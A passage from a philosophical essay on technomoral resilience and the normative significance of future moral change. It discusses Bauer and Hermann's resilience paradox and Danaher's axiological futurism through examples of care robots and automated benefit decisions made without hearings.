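One objection is that resilience may become mere adjustment. An employer who installs robots to save on wages could send the nurses on a resilience course and treat anyone who complained as not resilient enough. Bauer and Hermann reject an ideal of heroic endurance, and accept that opposing a technology is sometimes better than adapting to it. They describe a "resilience paradox", in which people accept so much disturbance that nothing changes, until the system becomes rigid and more likely to break. Hermann adds in Justice Everywhere's *The Need for Technomoral Resilience* that care workers urgently need structural changes such as better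 pay, and that individuals shouldn't carry the whole burden.

This answers the charge that Bauer and Hermann want people to put up with anything, but it gives the nurse no guidance on when to adapt and when to resist. They also haven't yet tested whether their kind of education makes anyone more resilient. And the nurse has an advantage many people lack, because she is still in the room and can change what the robot does. The caseworker may have lost her job, and the applicant never had any control over the software.

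A rough test for the resilience Bauer and Hermann hoped for is whether, after a few years, the staff have changed the software through their objections as well as revising their own expectations. If they have revised their expectations several times while the software works exactly as it did when it arrived, they have only adjusted.

### What to make of future moralities

In *Axiological Futurism*, Danaher argues that researchers should study the future of human values systematically. Such a study might one day find that people in 2060 will almost certainly accept being refused without a hearing. It isn't obvious whether that finding should change anyone's mind now about whether such refusals are acceptable.

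In *The normative significance of future moral revolutions*, Danaher and Hopster (2022) identify eight possible answers to the question of what likely moral revolutions mean for people's present norms, without defending any of them. Some answers concern what people should do and others what they should believe, and they depend to varying degrees on assumptions about ethics and metaethics. In *The Normative Significance of Future Moral Revolutions (New Paper)* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2022), Danaher stresses how much the answer depends on people's certainty about the future.

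In the benefit office example, what someone has reason to do depends partly on how sure they are about what will happen. Someone who is sure that hearings will disappear, and thinks this would be a loss, has a reason to act now, perhaps by campaigning for a constitutional right to a hearing. Someone equally sure who expects later generations to be wiser might defend hearings less firmly. Someone who can't tell what will happen has a reason to keep the choice open. The office could keep training a few caseworkers and recording what applicants tell them, so that later officials could compare the two systems.

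People have good reason to be humble about their present norms. Evan G. Williams, in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, points out that hundreds of generations have believed they had the right values. The Romans thought they were civilised because they had abolished human sacrifice, but they still owned slaves and crucified people. People today are probably wrong about something too, but this doesn't show that they are wrong about hearings. It also doesn't show that people in 2060 will be right, since they too will believe they have the right values.

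A forecast of future morality should influence moral judgments today only if the change would come from better evidence or argument. If people in 2060 have tried systems with and without hearings and found that hearings hardly ever corrected a mistake or mattered to anyone, people today could learn from that. But if they have simply never seen a hearing, the forecast is no reason to abolish hearings now.
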